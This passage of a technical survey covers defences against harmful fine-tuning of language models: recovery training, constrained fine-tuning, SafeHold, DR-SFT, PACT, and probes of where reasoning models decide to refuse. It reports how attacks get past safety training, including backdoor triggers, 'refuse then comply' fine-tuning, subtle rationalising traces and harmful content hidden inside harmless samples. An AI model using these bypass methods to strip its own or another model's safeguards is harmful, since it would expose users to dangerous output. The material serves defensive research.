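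According to Peng and colleagues' experiments, half the prompts should have no flawed start. When every harmful prompt had one, the model did not learn to begin reasoning safely on its own. Supplying safe starts worked worse than supplying none, probably because the model could earn the reward just by continuing them.

*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to recover from its own mistakes. During training, a separate safety classifier reads each trace and marks the first token at which it becomes unsafe. The method cuts the trace there, stores it, and later has the model continue it, with a reward for a safe answer. As the model changes, new mistakes replace old ones in the store. On Qwen3-8B, this gave safe responses to 95.1% of a set of jailbreak prompts, compared with 80.2% for RECAP and 82.8% for the same reinforcement learning without recovery training. RECAP's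 borrowed traces thus no longer helped on this stronger model, perhaps because they no longer resembled the mistakes it makes.

### Trained depth and the length of a trace

If recovery worked only at the depths seen in training, Qi and colleagues' examples would be of little use in a long trace.

| Method | Type of model | Unsafe text before recovery in training | Share of a 3,000-token trace |
|---|---|---|---|
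| Safety recovery examples | Chat | Up to 100 tokens | Up to 3% |
| DeepRefusal | Chat | 20 to 25 tokens | Under 1% |
| AdvChain | Reasoning | A passage inserted within the trace | Varies |
| RECAP | Reasoning | First 500 words, or roughly 650 tokens | About 22% |
| Self-ReSET | Reasoning | The model's own trace up to its first unsafe token | Varies |

In chat models, recovery extends beyond the trained depth but weakens. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested models trained with Qi and colleagues' method on much longer harmful starts, cut from answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens. After 500 harmful tokens, a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B trained this way refused between 47% and 61% of the time on four sets of requests, while the original refused at most 1.3% of the time. Models trained this way averaged about 40% at this depth, and refusals declined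 steadily as the starts grew longer, up to 2,500 tokens. The researchers looked for refusal phrases only in the next 50 tokens, so a model that recovered later counted as a failure. Even so, a developer who trains to a depth of 100 tokens shouldn't assume the model will recover at 2,000.

The results for reasoning models are better. Peng and colleagues varied RECAP's flawed starts from 100 to 700 words and found that safety generally improved up to 500 words, then declined at 700. They also replaced the entire trace with an unsafe one, so the model could recover only in its final answer. A Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters still answered safely 98.1% of the time, compared with 70.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. For a Qwen-based model with 14 billion parameters, the figures were 96.5% and 73.5%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues likewise report that recovery after Self-ReSET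 stayed stable as they lengthened the unsafe part of the trace.

Subtle traces were much harder to recover from than long ones. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also used traces that gradually make a harmful request seem less serious, so that no single step is obviously wrong. Two DeepSeek models recovered from only 23.5% and 37% of these traces after Self-ReSET, and from 2.0% and 10.5% after RECAP. Recovery therefore seems to depend more on whether the model can tell that the trace has gone wrong than on the trace's length. An attacker who chooses the fine-tuning data could exploit this by writing traces in which the harmful conclusion looks reasonable.

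### Recovery after further fine-tuning

None of these tests changes the trained model's weights. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned their deepened Llama model on the six datasets they had used to test constrained fine-tuning. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, and the constrained runs include warm-up.

| Training data | Original, ordinary | Deepened, ordinary | Original, constrained | Deepened, constrained |
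|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 55.2 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Identity shifting | 79.5 | 53.9 | 8.1 | 3.0 |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9 | 80.0 | 10.9 | 12.7 |
| SAMSum | 23.4 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K | 3.3 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.3 |

Deepening protected the model well against fine-tuning on harmless datasets. On SAMSum, attack success after ordinary fine-tuning was 2.1%, lower than the 3.2% that constrained fine-tuning achieved on the original model. But after each of the three attacks that used harmful data, the deepened model still complied with more than half of harmful requests. This is unsurprising because ordinary fine-tuning on a 300-token harmful response trains the model to continue the response at each of the 299 tokens after the first, which is the opposite of what a recovery example trains it to do.

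These figures also overstate how well recovery survives. The test requests came without a harmful start, so a model could pass by refusing from the first token, even if it could no longer recover after a harmful start. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested recovery directly by fine-tuning the deepened Gemma model on Alpaca, a dataset of harmless general instructions, and then supplying 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The model's refusal rate fell from 90% to 10% after 50 fine-tuning updates. A probe could still detect that the text was harmful, so the fine-tuning had removed the model's tendency to act on that information more than the information itself.

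Developers have good reason to try combining recovery training with constrained fine-tuning. A deepened reference model is more likely than an ordinary one to refuse after an opening such as "Sure", and the constraint can then preserve that refusal. Without warm-up, starting from the deepened model lowered attack success under constrained fine-tuning from 29.1% to 9.4% for harmful examples and from 69.6% to 28.8% for identity shifting, but raised it from 9.7% to 16.4% for the backdoor. With warm-up, the differences were smaller and also mixed, and Qi and colleagues concluded that the combination was not consistently better.

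Combining recovery training with a constraint on the answer's first tokens might help more in a reasoning model. A RECAP-trained reference model usually refuses even after an unsafe trace, and the constraint could help preserve that refusal during later fine-tuning. This is an inference, since the tests did not include further fine-tuning. No published experiment appears to have trained a reasoning model to recover and then attacked it with harmful fine-tuning, and the Gemma result suggests that the recovery could disappear quickly.

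## What happens in chat models when the harm comes after the protected tokens

A chat model can open with a refusal and then give a harmful answer. Safety-trained models rarely do this, so constrained fine-tuning can protect the opening tokens and leave later ones almost free to change. But harmful fine-tuning can change what the model writes after a refusal, and the defence then fails even without a reasoning trace.

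### Harm after a refusing opening

Let $R$ mean that the response to a harmful request $x$ opens with a refusal, $\bar R$ that it opens in any other way, and $H$ that it contains harmful content. The probability of harm is a sum over the two kinds of opening:

$$P(H\mid x)=P(R\mid x)\,P(H\mid R,x)+P(\bar R\mid x)\,P(H\mid \bar R,x).$$

A constraint on the first tokens controls $P(R\mid x)$, but it has little effect on the probability of harm after either kind of opening, because that probability depends on later tokens.

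Suppose that a defence holds refusing openings at 95%, and that harm follows 87% of the other openings. If harm follows a refusing opening 3% of the time, the total is

$$0.95\times0.03+0.05\times0.87\approx0.07.$$

If harm follows a refusing opening 65% of the time, the total is

$$0.95\times0.65+0.05\times0.87\approx0.66.$$

The model opens with a refusal equally often in both cases. In the second case, a perfect defence of the opening would raise the share of responses that open with a refusal from 95% to 100%, but would lower the total only from 66% to 65%.

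The 3% is close to the rate Qi and colleagues measured in base models whose responses began with a full refusal phrase. Fine-tuning can push the rate much higher. In *No, of Course I Can!*, Kazdan, Puri and colleagues (2026) report that fine-tuning models to refuse first and then comply gets past defences that protect only the first tokens, in both commercial and open models. Lyu and colleagues argue more generally that anything that starts a harmful continuation partway through a model's response can bypass safety training.

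### The five-token constraint against later harm

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) directly tests constrained fine-tuning on training responses that turn harmful only after the protected tokens. The model was Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which is much smaller than the models Qi and colleagues used. The table gives attack success rates in per cent on two sets of harmful requests, HEx-PHI (the 330 instructions that Qi and colleagues used) and AdvBench. An attack counts as successful if GPT-4o did not judge the response safe. Before fine-tuning, the rates were 24.6% on HEx-PHI and 9.8% on AdvBench.

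| Fine-tuning | Harm from the start, HEx-PHI | Harm from the start, AdvBench | Later harm, HEx-PHI | Later harm, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 96.7 | 95.5 | 96.4 |
| Constrained | 64.2 | 48.5 | 94.2 | 99.0 |

The constraint gave no useful protection when the harm came after the protected tokens. In a published sample response, the constrained model declines to help with a cyberattack and then gives instructions for it.

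This result follows from the training objective, which resists only rises in a token's probability above the reference model's. If the reference model would probably have written the first five tokens of a training response anyway, their probabilities have little room to rise, so the constraint has almost no effect. After the fifth token, $\beta$ is only 0.1, so a token's log-probability must rise by 11 nats before the weight on further training falls to half, since $2\sigma(-0.1\times11)\approx0.5$. That is a 60,000-fold increase in probability, enough to make a token that the reference model would almost never write into a likely one.

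The constraint was already weak in this small model when the harm came at the start. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the same researchers found attack success of only 13.3% and 4.6% after constrained fine-tuning on the harmful data, and they suspect the $\beta$ values need tuning for each model. Better values for the first five tokens might well have helped against early harm, but they would be unlikely to help against later harm because the model learns it at positions those values don't cover.

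### Anchoring the first token and training on whole refusals

In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model fine-tuned on harmful data goes on to produce harmful content after refusing. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a programming model from Alibaba, on 300 harmful programming requests with compliant answers. They then gave it 110 other harmful requests, grouped by the probability that the fine-tuned model would open with a refusal.

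| Initial refusal probability | Requests | Refused at first, then gave harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 |

Even when the model was almost certain to open with a refusal, it went on to produce harmful content for 22 of 32 requests (69%). The rate among responses that did open with a refusal must be at least that high, because some of the other ten may have opened differently. The result covers only one model and a few requests, so the true rate could plausibly be about 50% to 80%. At any rate in that range, protecting the opening tokens would do little to prevent harm.

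The fine-tuned models' activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. In three models that complied with about 97% or more of the harmful test requests, a probe separated the two kinds almost perfectly. Tian and colleagues concluded that a defence has to preserve what the model writes as well as what its activations represent.

Their own defence, SafeHold, adds two losses to ordinary fine-tuning. The provider chooses eight harmful requests, $s_1,\dots,s_8$, and one standard refusal $r$ of $K$ tokens, and keeps them the same for every customer. The total loss is

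$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{customer}}+0.6\,\mathcal L_{\text{anchor}}+\mathcal L_{\text{refusal}},$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{customer}}$ is the ordinary loss on the customer's data. The anchoring loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{anchor}}=\frac18\sum_{i=1}^{8}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_i)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_i)\big).$$

It compares the two models' distributions over the whole vocabulary, but only for the first response token. The other loss trains the model to write the entire refusal:

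$$\mathcal L_{\text{refusal}}=-\frac{1}{8K}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log\pi_\theta(r_c\mid s_i,r_{<c}).$$

Unlike constrained fine-tuning, SafeHold leaves the customer's loss unchanged and counters it with the provider's examples at every update. The provider therefore doesn't need to know where the harm is in the customer's data, but SafeHold relies on eight requests and one refusal to preserve refusals on all other requests.

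Tian and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 300 harmful examples from general domains for 600 updates, then tested them on three sets of requests for malicious code. When a response began with a refusal, they scored it by what came after the refusal. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the three sets.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary | Anchoring alone | Anchoring and first refusal token | Whole refusals alone | SafeHold |
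|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 21.5 | 95.8 | 28.5 | 79.2 | 41.0 | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 54.0 | 97.3 | 63.8 | 80.6 | 57.5 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.8 | 94.8 | 76.7 | 51.4 | 33.1 | 16.4 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 60.2 | 95.0 | 95.2 | 56.1 | 63.0 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7 | 92.5 | 95.4 | 41.0 | 22.1 | 10.2 |
| Average | 52.0 | 95.1 | 71.9 | 61.7 | 43.3 | 23.1 |

Training with the anchoring loss alone is the closest published test of protecting only the first position. Attacks still succeed 71.9% of the time on average, about three times the rate with both losses. Training only on whole refusals gives an average of 43.3%, with a lower rate than anchoring alone in every model except Qwen.

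Harm after a refusing opening probably explains only part of anchoring's poor results. At best, anchoring keeps a model as likely to refuse as it was before training, and most of these models already complied with more than half of the requests. The five models rank in the same order before training and after training with anchoring alone, which suggests that a weak reference model contributes to the failure. Tian and colleagues report how likely the models were to open with a refusal after the full defence, but not after anchoring alone, so the results can't separate the two causes.

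A cleaner comparison is between the two versions that combine anchoring with refusal training, one on only the first token of the refusal and the other on all of it. Adding the later tokens lowers average attack success from 61.7% to 23.1%. Training on the first token alone may give so little protection because the standard refusal starts with "I'm sorry", which Llama-3.1 splits into "I", "'m" and "sorry". A model that has learned to start with "I" can still continue with an offer to help.

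Stronger anchoring did not solve the problem. On Llama-3.1-8B, attack success with anchoring alone fell from 76.7% to 47.2% when the anchoring weight rose from 0.6 to 1.5, but climbed to 92.4% at a weight of 3. Even with the best of these weights for each model, attack success was 8 to 69 percentage points higher with anchoring alone than with SafeHold.

SafeHold is also sensitive to its settings. Halving the weight on whole refusals raises the average attack success rate to about 49%, which is worse than training on whole refusals alone. Doubling the weight gives about 38%. The ablation used a single random seed, so the exact figures are less reliable than the large differences between versions.

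With the defence, the models refused an average of 2.7% of harmless test requests, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning, so the defence did not work by making them refuse everything. They also scored higher on a standard programming test than they did after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Locating harmful tokens anywhere in a response

A provider could also reduce training on harmful tokens wherever they occur. An and colleagues studied customer data in which harmful content sits inside otherwise harmless samples. Filters that judge whole samples miss more of this content than they do when harmful samples stand alone. Fixed position weights also work poorly on such data. They constrain the start of the response most strictly, but that text may belong to the harmless task, in which case the constraint slows useful learning and only loosely limits training on the harmful tokens that come later.

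The Dual-Reference SFT (DR-SFT) defence uses two frozen reference models: the original safety-trained model and a copy that the defender has deliberately made unsafe by fine-tuning it on 2,500 harmful examples. The defender compares the probabilities that the two models assign to each token in the customer's data. If the unsafe model assigns a token a much higher probability than the safe one does, the token is probably part of a harmful answer. If the two probabilities are similar, or the safe model's is higher, training proceeds normally.

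Let $p_t$ be the safe model's probability for the token at position $t$, and $n_t$ the unsafe model's. DR-SFT computes a control value

$$\eta_t=1-4\min\left(\frac{p_t}{p_t+n_t},\,\frac12\right),$$

which is close to 1 for a suspicious token and equals $-1$ when $p_t\geq n_t$. The gradient at position $t$ is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by

$$\sigma\big(\beta(\eta_t r_{n,t}-r_{p,t})\big)\,(1-\eta_t),$$

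where $r_{p,t}$ and $r_{n,t}$ are the fine-tuned model's log-probability for the token minus that of the safe and the unsafe model. An and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001 at every position, so the sigmoid stays very close to one half. Substituting $\eta_t$ then gives a simple approximate weight:

$$w_t\approx\min\left(1,\,\frac{2p_t}{p_t+n_t}\right).$$

If both models give a token a probability of 0.30, its weight is 1. If the safe model gives it 0.01 and the unsafe model 0.50, the weight is about 0.04, and the fine-tuned model learns almost nothing from it. The formula doesn't depend on the token's position, so it applies equally to the fifth token and the five-hundredth.

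The next table gives attack success rates in per cent after fine-tuning on mixed samples. The harmless part came from GSM8K (mathematics) or SAMSum (summaries), and the harmful part from the 100 harmful examples described earlier or from BeaverTails.

| Model | Mixed data | Ordinary | Constrained | DR-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GSM8K, harmful examples | 42.2 | 20.3 | 1.3 |
| | GSM8K, BeaverTails | 37.7 | 22.1 | 2.9 |
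| | SAMSum, harmful examples | 77.2 | 74.7 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K, harmful examples | 81.2 | 51.8 | 33.3 |
| | GSM8K, BeaverTails | 54.5 | 48.7 | 26.5 |
| | SAMSum, harmful examples | 83.3 | 74.1 | 40.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | GSM8K, harmful examples | 91.5 | 51.8 | 42.0 |
| | GSM8K, BeaverTails | 59.7 | 50.7 | 19.0 |
| | SAMSum, harmful examples | 90.0 | 82.7 | 75.4 |

The Gemma results are the fairest test of constrained fine-tuning, because An and colleagues included warm-up only in the Gemma runs. Constrained fine-tuning held attack success to 10.1% when the harmful examples stood alone. Attack success reached 51.8% with the same examples inside mathematics samples and 82.7% with them inside summary samples.

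DR-SFT has the lowest attack success rate in every row, and its task performance is at most about four points below that of ordinary fine-tuning. But the rate is close to zero only for Llama on the mathematics mixtures, and three-quarters of harmful requests still succeed on Gemma with summaries. DR-SFT also does better than constrained fine-tuning when only a small part of the data is harmful. With 1% mixed samples, attack success on Qwen is 31.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, 27.2% after constrained fine-tuning and 16.3% after DR-SFT.

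An and colleagues also tested backdoors. In one test on Gemma, attacks with the trigger succeeded 91.2% of the time after ordinary training, 80.8% with the constraint and 19.6% with DR-SFT. Without the trigger, all three versions complied with fewer than 0.1% of requests.

The method can only detect harm that the unsafe model has learned to produce. If the customer's data contains a kind of harm that the unsafe model wasn't trained on, the two references may assign similar probabilities to its tokens, which then get full weight. If the references are identical, the loss becomes constrained fine-tuning with $\beta=0.002$ at every position, which is practically ordinary training. Covering the relevant kinds of harm seems to matter more than the number of examples, since cutting the unsafe model's training set from 2,500 examples to 500 raised attack success on BeaverTails only from 14.3% to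 15.1%, although 250 examples gave 19.8%.

The signal also weakens as a harmful passage continues. An and colleagues found the strongest suppression at the early tokens of harmful responses, as expected if safety alignment is shallow. DR-SFT is therefore better at stopping the model from learning to start a harmful passage than from learning to continue one.

*Shape it Up!* proposes a way to find harm without an unsafe reference model. It uses a guardrail model, which is a separate model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The guardrail reads each training response in steps of five tokens and estimates the probability $V$ that the response so far is safe. The loss for those five tokens is then

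$$V\,\mathcal L_{\text{ordinary}}+0.5\,(1-V)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

This method trains the model as usual on safe text and mostly pulls it back towards the reference model on unsafe text. In the test where constrained fine-tuning failed completely, it kept attack success to 21.8% on HEx-PHI and 8.1% on AdvBench, slightly below the original model's rates. Its protection depends on the guardrail recognising harm from an unfinished response.

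### When the reference model has read the harm too

Late in a harmful training response, the reference model may itself continue with harmful text, in which case pulling the fine-tuned model towards it gives little protection. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with PACT, a defence that constrains about 50 safety-related tokens at every position of the response.

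To choose these tokens, they have a safety-trained model answer harmful requests. At each position $t$, they compare its next-token distribution with that of the base model. The score of a token $v$ is the average difference

$$d(v)=\mathbb E_{x,t}\big[\pi_{\text{safe}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})-\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\big],$$

and PACT keeps the 50 tokens with the highest scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide", "but" and "assistant". Each model gets its own list.

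Wang and colleagues tested these safety tokens by changing their scores in the Qwen base model while it responded to harmful requests. Making the tokens more likely lowered attack success from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same to random tokens had almost no effect. Blocking the safety tokens raised attack success only to 41.5%. Boosting these tokens is therefore a powerful way to produce refusals, but the model could often avoid harm without them.

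During fine-tuning, PACT adds a penalty for changing the relative probabilities of the safety tokens. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each one by $d(v)$, rescales the results to sum to 1, and uses KL divergence to compare them with the fine-tuned model's probabilities for the same tokens. Tokens with higher $d(v)$ scores count for more, and the penalty doesn't restrict the probabilities of other tokens.

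To correct a misled reference, PACT runs the reference model twice at each position. The first run sees the customer's prompt and the response so far, and the second sees only the response. Wang and colleagues argue that the version without the prompt gives a safety signal that harmful context affects less. If $z_{\text{full}}$ and $z_{\text{resp}}$ are the scores from the two runs before conversion to probabilities, PACT uses the mixture

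$$z_{\text{mix}}=(1-c_t)\,z_{\text{full}}+c_t\,z_{\text{resp}}.$$

The mixing weight $c_t$ depends on how widely each model spreads its probability over the 50 safety tokens. Let $I$ be the fraction of those tokens needed to cover 90% of that probability. Then $c_t=\sigma(I_{\text{fine-tuned}}-I_{\text{resp}})$, so the version without the prompt counts for more when the fine-tuned model is less certain which safety token to use. Both values of $I$ lie between 0 and 1, so $c_t$ stays between about 0.27 and 0.73, and the correction is never far from an even mixture, whether or not the training sample is harmful.

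This correction accounts for most of PACT's benefit. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a news-classification task with 10% harmful data and measured attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. With a KL penalty on the whole vocabulary at every position, attack success was 73.0%. Restricting the penalty to safety tokens lowered it to 69.0%, and weighting them by $d(v)$ lowered it to 51.5%. Adding the reference without the prompt lowered it to 10.5%. Constrained fine-tuning had an attack success of 45.5% in the same setting, so constraining every position was an improvement only once the reference model gave a better signal.

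PACT also did better than constrained fine-tuning on four models trained on GSM8K with 10% harmful data. Attack success on HarmBench ranged from 0% to 29.5% with PACT and from 34.5% to 80.0% with constrained fine-tuning. On Qwen, PACT kept mathematics accuracy at 80.9%, close to the 81.7% of ordinary training, while constrained fine-tuning lowered it to 56.0%. Training with PACT took 60% longer than ordinary fine-tuning and used 82% more memory. PACT could also cause over-refusal because it preserves words such as "cannot" throughout a response, but Wang and colleagues did not measure this.

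Another test used training data with refusal-like openings and harmful content later on. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attack success on HarmBench was 95.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 5.5% with PACT, so the defence did not depend on harm appearing in the first few words. However, PACT applies its correction $c_t$ at full strength only for an initial stretch of tokens and then reduces it exponentially, so nearly all of the signal at late positions comes from the reference model conditioned on both the prompt and the harmful text.

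## When a reasoning model settles on refusing

On a chat model, a defender can usually assume that the first few tokens settle whether the model refuses, even if fine-tuning can add harm later. The worry is that reasoning models decide somewhere in the trace, long after any first-token constraint has ended. Three studies bear on this, none involving a fine-tuning attack, and they seem at first to disagree. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the trace can decide the outcome, either in its first sentence or gradually, depending on the model. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, could predict the outcome from the first token of the trace. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, found that signs of refusal persisted through the trace and vanished at its end.

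### Whether the trace makes a difference

If a model settles on refusing before it starts to reason, whether it refuses shouldn't depend on which trace it writes. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this on the two small distilled DeepSeek models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. For each prompt, a model wrote five traces and then five answers after each trace, for up to 25 answers. The main set had 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. The researchers added 500 more borderline prompts for this comparison because GPT-OSS in particular refused so much of the main set. A judge model saw the prompt and the answer but not the trace, and scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (specific and convincing compliance).

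They compared the standard deviation of the scores across all answers to a prompt with the standard deviation among answers that follow the same trace, averaged over the traces. Suppose a prompt has two traces, and every answer scores 0 after one and 1 after the other. The standard deviation is 0.5 over all answers but 0 within each trace, so the trace accounts for all of the variation. If the trace had no influence, the two numbers would be about equal in a large sample.

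| Model | Mean compliance score | Standard deviation over all answers to a prompt | Standard deviation after the same trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Llama-based, 8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek, Qwen-based, 7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace lowers the variation in every model, but these averages overstate the effect because each trace has only five answers. Suppose 24 of 25 answers refuse and one complies purely by chance. The standard deviation over all 25 is 0.196. Within traces, it is 0.4 for the trace with the odd answer and 0 for the other four, which averages 0.08. The standard deviation falls by more than half even though the trace has no effect. The falls in the first three models are no larger than that, but GPT-OSS's is fifteenfold, which chance can't explain.

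Individual prompts give much better evidence. When asked to teach someone identity theft, the Llama-based DeepSeek model wrote two traces that were always followed by full compliance and three that were always followed by refusal. Such a clean split would almost never happen by chance, and all four models had prompts like this. So the trace settles the outcome for some prompts.

A prompt is harder to interpret when its outcomes vary little. GPT-OSS usually reached the same outcome whichever trace it wrote. It may have decided before the trace began, or it may have reasoned its way to the same conclusion every time. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that their comparison can't distinguish these cases.

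### Resampling from each sentence

Yamaguchi and colleagues split traces into sentences to find where the outcome forms. They kept the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and had the model write the rest of the trace and a new answer ten times from each cutoff. Once the ten outcomes agree, the text so far has settled whether the model refuses. Of the methods in the three studies, this comes closest to measuring the refusal decision directly.

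They applied it to the Llama-based DeepSeek model and GPT-OSS, using 32 prompts for each. They chose atypical prompts, where the outcome varied widely and the trace determined it. The standard deviation had to be at least 0.43 across all of a prompt's answers and at most 0.03 among answers that followed the same trace.

In the DeepSeek model, the variation fell sharply over the first few sentences, and in many cases after just the first. The researchers then made the model start its trace with a particular sentence and complete the output 15 times. The table gives mean compliance scores for some of these openings, both for this model and for the Qwen-based DeepSeek model given the same sentences. Each sentence began with "Okay, so", which the table omits.

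| Request | Start of the trace | Llama-based model | Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| | "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| | "I'm trying to figure out how to educate someone" | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Insults about a classmate | "I need to come up with some comments" | 0.99 | 0.93 |
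| | "I need to figure out how to respond" | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Stealing personal data | "I'm trying to figure out how to steal someone's personal information" | 0.48 | 0.65 |

The models mostly refuse after opening sentences that describe the request as coming from somebody else, and mostly comply after ones in which the model takes on the task as its own. The two models may have similar scores because they share a teacher, DeepSeek's R1, though nobody has tried the sentences on R1 itself.

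The first sentence of a reasoning trace doesn't always determine whether the model refuses. Yamaguchi and colleagues list 28 openings for six prompts. In the Llama-based model, 16 of them led to a mean score of at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. The other 12 led to scores in between, so the outcome was less certain, and for the opening about stealing personal data it was close to a coin toss.

A constraint on the first five tokens would cover some of these differences and miss others. "Okay, so" is three tokens, so "I'm" and "someone is" diverge at the fourth, inside the window. But "I need to come up with" and "I need to figure out" diverge only at the seventh, and one leads to compliance and the other to refusal. A whole opening sentence is usually about 20 tokens or more, so even in the model that settled earliest, the published five-token window would cover only part of the text that matters.

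In GPT-OSS, by contrast, the variation fell gradually over the trace, so no single sentence was decisive. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest this may be because distillation teaches a model to imitate the form of deliberation without all of its function, whereas GPT-OSS learned through reinforcement learning to reason about safety policies. They add that the two models differ in size, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of training.

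The prompts differ too. The examples for the DeepSeek model include identity theft and fake news meant to cause panic. Those for GPT-OSS include a post arguing for a ban on surrogacy and a question about phrases that might unintentionally trigger thoughts of self-harm. GPT-OSS refuses most clearly harmful requests every time, so they could not pass the selection. Its gradual pattern may simply be typical of hard cases. At most about a tenth of its prompts could have been this variable, since its average standard deviation was 0.045 and every selected prompt had at least 0.43.

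### Predicting the outcome from the first token

Ri and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning on a broader range of prompts. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, most of them written to get around safety training, and up to 6,750 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Each model produced one output per prompt, and four classifiers voted on whether the final answer was a refusal.

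The researchers then trained a probe to predict that result from the model's activations at the first token of the trace, and always tested it on prompts it had not trained on. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen compliance, was between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. When the probe had to classify each output as a refusal or a compliance, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) was between 76% and 88%.

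A second classifier, given only the text of the first token, did hardly better than guessing, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60 on pooled harmful and harmless prompts. But the activations at that token, which depend on the whole prompt the model has already processed, predict the outcome well. Ri and colleagues also trained probes at 20 positions along the prompt and found that the outcome was hard to predict until close to the end, where prediction suddenly improved.

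Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *First Token Matters* that nearly all of the traces they sampled from two distilled DeepSeek models began with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse. In one analysis, these two words had almost all of the probability in the last layer, with 0.55 for "Okay" and 0.45 for "Alright".

This matters for a first-token constraint because constrained fine-tuning acts on token probabilities, not activations. Keeping "I cannot" likely preserves most of a chat model's refusal, but these reasoning models open with "Okay", and keeping that likely does nothing to preserve refusal. A fine-tuned model could match the reference model exactly at the first token and still comply with every request. The first token carries almost no information about refusal when the model chooses it, although Yang, Yu and colleagues made the models safer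 by forcing the trace to open with a word about safety.

The probe's success also doesn't show that the outcome is fixed at the first token. Suppose that a model refuses half of its prompts 85% of the time and the other half 15% of the time, and that something late in the trace settles each case. A probe that can only recognise which half a prompt belongs to will have an AUROC of

$$0.85\times0.85+\tfrac12\,(0.85\times0.15+0.15\times0.85)=0.85.$$

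The first term is the chance that the refusal comes from the first half and the compliance from the second. The rest covers pairs from the same half, where the probe does no better than chance. The total is within the range that Ri and colleagues measured, yet in this example the outcome of every prompt remains undecided until late in the trace. Their result shows that the prompt strongly affects which outcome is more likely. Finding out when the outcome stops changing requires resampling.

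### Cutting traces short

Ri and colleagues did a form of resampling as well. For each prompt, a model wrote eight traces. The researchers cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length, or left it whole, and had the model give its final answer from that point eight times. If $q$ is the share of those eight answers that refuse, the continuation variance is the average of

$$4q(1-q)$$

over the traces. It is 0 if the eight answers always agree and 1 if they always split evenly. Tossing a fair coin for each answer would give 0.875 on average, because eight tosses rarely split exactly in half.

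When the first 20% of the trace was kept, the continuation variance was below 0.2 in all four models, and it fell further as more of the trace was kept. For scale, a variance of 0.19 corresponds to one answer in 20 going against the majority ($4\times0.05\times0.95=0.19$). Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the trace, and they compare the rest to completing a text whose direction is already set.

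The measure doesn't quite support that conclusion. It shows whether the answers from one cut agree with each other, but not whether they agree with the answers from a later cut. For example, a trace might always yield a refusal if the model has to stop after 20%, and always yield compliance if the model finishes reasoning. Its continuation variance would be zero at both points, even though the outcome had reversed.

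*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) has names for the two quantities, though it studies correct answers rather than refusals. A model's commitment at some point in its trace is the chance that it would answer correctly if it had to stop reasoning there. Its verdict is the chance that its final answer will be correct if it continues. Ri and colleagues measured the refusal equivalent of the commitment. Yamaguchi and colleagues let the model finish its trace, so they measured the equivalent of the verdict. A defender needs the equivalent of the verdict, because a fine-tuned model in normal use will continue reasoning.

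Continuation variance can also be low because one outcome was already much more likely before the trace began, in which case the answers would agree at any cut. This was probably true of many of Qwen3-8B's prompts, since it complied with 86.9% of the harmful ones and refused only 6.0% of the harmless ones. The earliest cut came at 20% of the trace, so the variance might have fallen before then or been low from the start.

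In another experiment, they generated 32 outputs for each prompt with reasoning switched off and 32 with it on, and checked whether the majority outcome changed. It stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful. Reasoning mostly made Qwen3, Olmo and Phi more likely to comply with both harmful and harmless requests, and GPT-OSS more likely to refuse them.

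### Deliberation that doesn't change the answer

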